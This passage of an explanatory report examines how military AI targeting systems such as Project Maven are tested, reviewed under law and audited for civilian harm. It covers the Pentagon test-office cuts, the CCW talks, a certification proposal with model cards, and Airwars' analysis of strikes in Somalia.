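The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether the armed forces' tests of major weapons are realistic and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work there.

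The order halved the independent staff who can question a test plan or notice that 3,000 trials amounted to only 30. It did not repeal the laws that require operational testing, and the services still run the tests. Public evidence doesn't show whether the staff cut has led to a weaker test of any particular autonomous weapon. Any damage would be hard to see from outside, because the office's own reports are one of the main ways the public learns about poor tests.

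### International law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy.

Reliability comes into an Article 36 review indirectly. A lawyer who has to judge whether troops can aim a weapon at military targets, and keep harm to civilians within legal limits, needs to know how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher. But Article 36 prescribes no test or failure rate, and it doesn't define how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new. A state could therefore decide that retraining a weapon's target-recognition software doesn't make it a new weapon. States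 also don't have to publish their reviews.

Many governments want more specific rules and have been negotiating within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

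The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding instrument, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

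The conference has so far added no duty to test. Existing humanitarian law still applies, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Even a strong treaty might leave out software like Maven, which recommends targets while people order the strikes. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) notes that the UN's description covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

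### A proposal for certification

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress write stricter rules for military AI into law. Companies would have to show that a system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before winning a contract.

Each system would come with a compulsory "model card", a standard document of a kind that AI companies already publish voluntarily. It would list the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, those in which they expected it to perform worse, the failures they had found, and the uses for which the system was not certified. A card for the Air Force recogniser that Simpson described could have recorded that developers had validated it only on slanted views from one sensor. Anyone about to use it on overhead pictures would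 then have had a written warning of a problem that the system's confidence did not reveal.

ARI also wants a person to have at least five seconds to decide before a weapon uses lethal force autonomously. It cites psychological research to argue that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time helps up to about seven. One of the studies tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, and their task was much simpler than a missile crew's. Commanders could waive the five-second minimum if they notified Congress, and the rule would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

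This part of the proposal is less convincing. ARI's main examples are the Patriot shootdowns, but Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption when it defends against missiles. ARI also writes that the operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case, but the Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. A five-second minimum would not have given the crew the independent evidence about the track that they lacked.

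#### Cost, secrecy and speed

Requiring proof of low failure rates would make certification expensive, since 3,000 independent field trials could use up much of a small company's budget. ARI doesn't ask for a particular rate, which makes its proposal cheaper but lets a company certify a system on little evidence. If the card stated the number of independent trials in each condition, a buyer could at least calculate a bound on the failure rate. Developers may also retrain a system many times after winning the contract, and the card would need a new edition each time.

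A list of failures would also be useful to an enemy. If a card listed a recogniser's failure to detect launchers under a certain kind of netting, the enemy would use that netting to hide its launchers. The Pentagon could classify the card and still show it to the programme managers, operators and members of Congress ARI has in mind, but independent researchers would then have no way to check it.

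The objection from speed has the most support inside the Pentagon. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. In it he asks for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued the corrected copy in November. Two days after signing the memo, he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

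A base that waits a year for a well-tested defence may lose people to drones that a poorly tested one would have stopped. But the memo also forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Retraining a recogniser ought to count as a material change, but an official under pressure to approve a system within days has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

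The memo allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. This is a sensible compromise if somebody collects evidence from the weapon's early use and is willing to withdraw the approval.

### Recorders and incident reports

Combat can provide far more trials than any test range, and under the conditions that matter. To learn from them, investigators need a record of what the sensors measured, how the software labelled it and with what confidence, which software version was running, and what the operator saw and did. The American batteries in the Gulf War had no such record because their commanders had left the portable recorders off. Uber's car had one, so the company's engineers could replay the crash through revised software.

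The U.S. military can't always tell whether AI played a part in a strike. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, draws on an investigation with The Independent into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. In February 2024, an American strike hit a parked car a few metres from him, on a night when U.S. forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

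When asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. These statements can't both be well founded. If the military doesn't know which strikes used the software, it can't calculate how often the software contributes to mistakes.

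The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The gap can be fixed if staff carry a similar notice through to the record of each strike and investigators ask about the technology behind the choice of target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that investigators have not so far examined that technology.

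The death toll in an official report also doesn't show whether a sensor, a recogniser or a person made the mistake. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) covers one such report, an unusually large admission to Congress about attacks in Yemen in 2025. Even a grave mistake doesn't automatically stop further use. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, complains that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

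Public incident databases depend on news reports and can repeat their errors. One example is *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. According to its AI-generated summary, Maven's recommendations contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, but the cause of that strike is still in dispute. Counting such entries to measure how often AI causes harm would mix allegations with findings.

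### Airwars' study of Somalia

Outcome studies ask whether fewer civilians die once a system is in use. In November 2026, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, tried to answer this for Maven's early use in Somalia. According to Manson's book, the software arrived at an American special forces base there in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of strikes attributed to U.S. forces in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the last row follows by division:

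| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect the rise in deaths per strike.

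Chance alone could explain the change in the share of harmful strikes. About 9 of 64 strikes (1 in 7) were harmful in one group, and about 31 of 153 (1 in 5) in the other. If the underlying risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time.

Maven arrived at nearly the same time as other changes. Shortly before, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened rules that had required commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, and so could Maven, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

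Airwars' figures are minimums for alleged strikes, so they depend on how well people in Somalia could report them. Above all, nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven.

The Intercept version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this modest claim but don't show that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi acknowledges the other causes.

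The Intercept's article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply includes no supporting figures.

One of Shabibi's cases, from Syria, shows why a system's accuracy in tests may not predict the outcomes of its use. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the fatal error was about who was in the vehicle, and a test of object detection would still count Maven's output as a success because it correctly detected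 a vehicle.

A better study would compare places where the rules changed in the same way but Maven arrived at different times. If harm per strike rose equally in both, the rules would be the more likely cause. Iraq and Syria can't easily serve as the comparison, because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia. The Pentagon could run a much better test by recording which strikes used Maven and comparing them with similar strikes that didn't. That comparison is getting harder, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.
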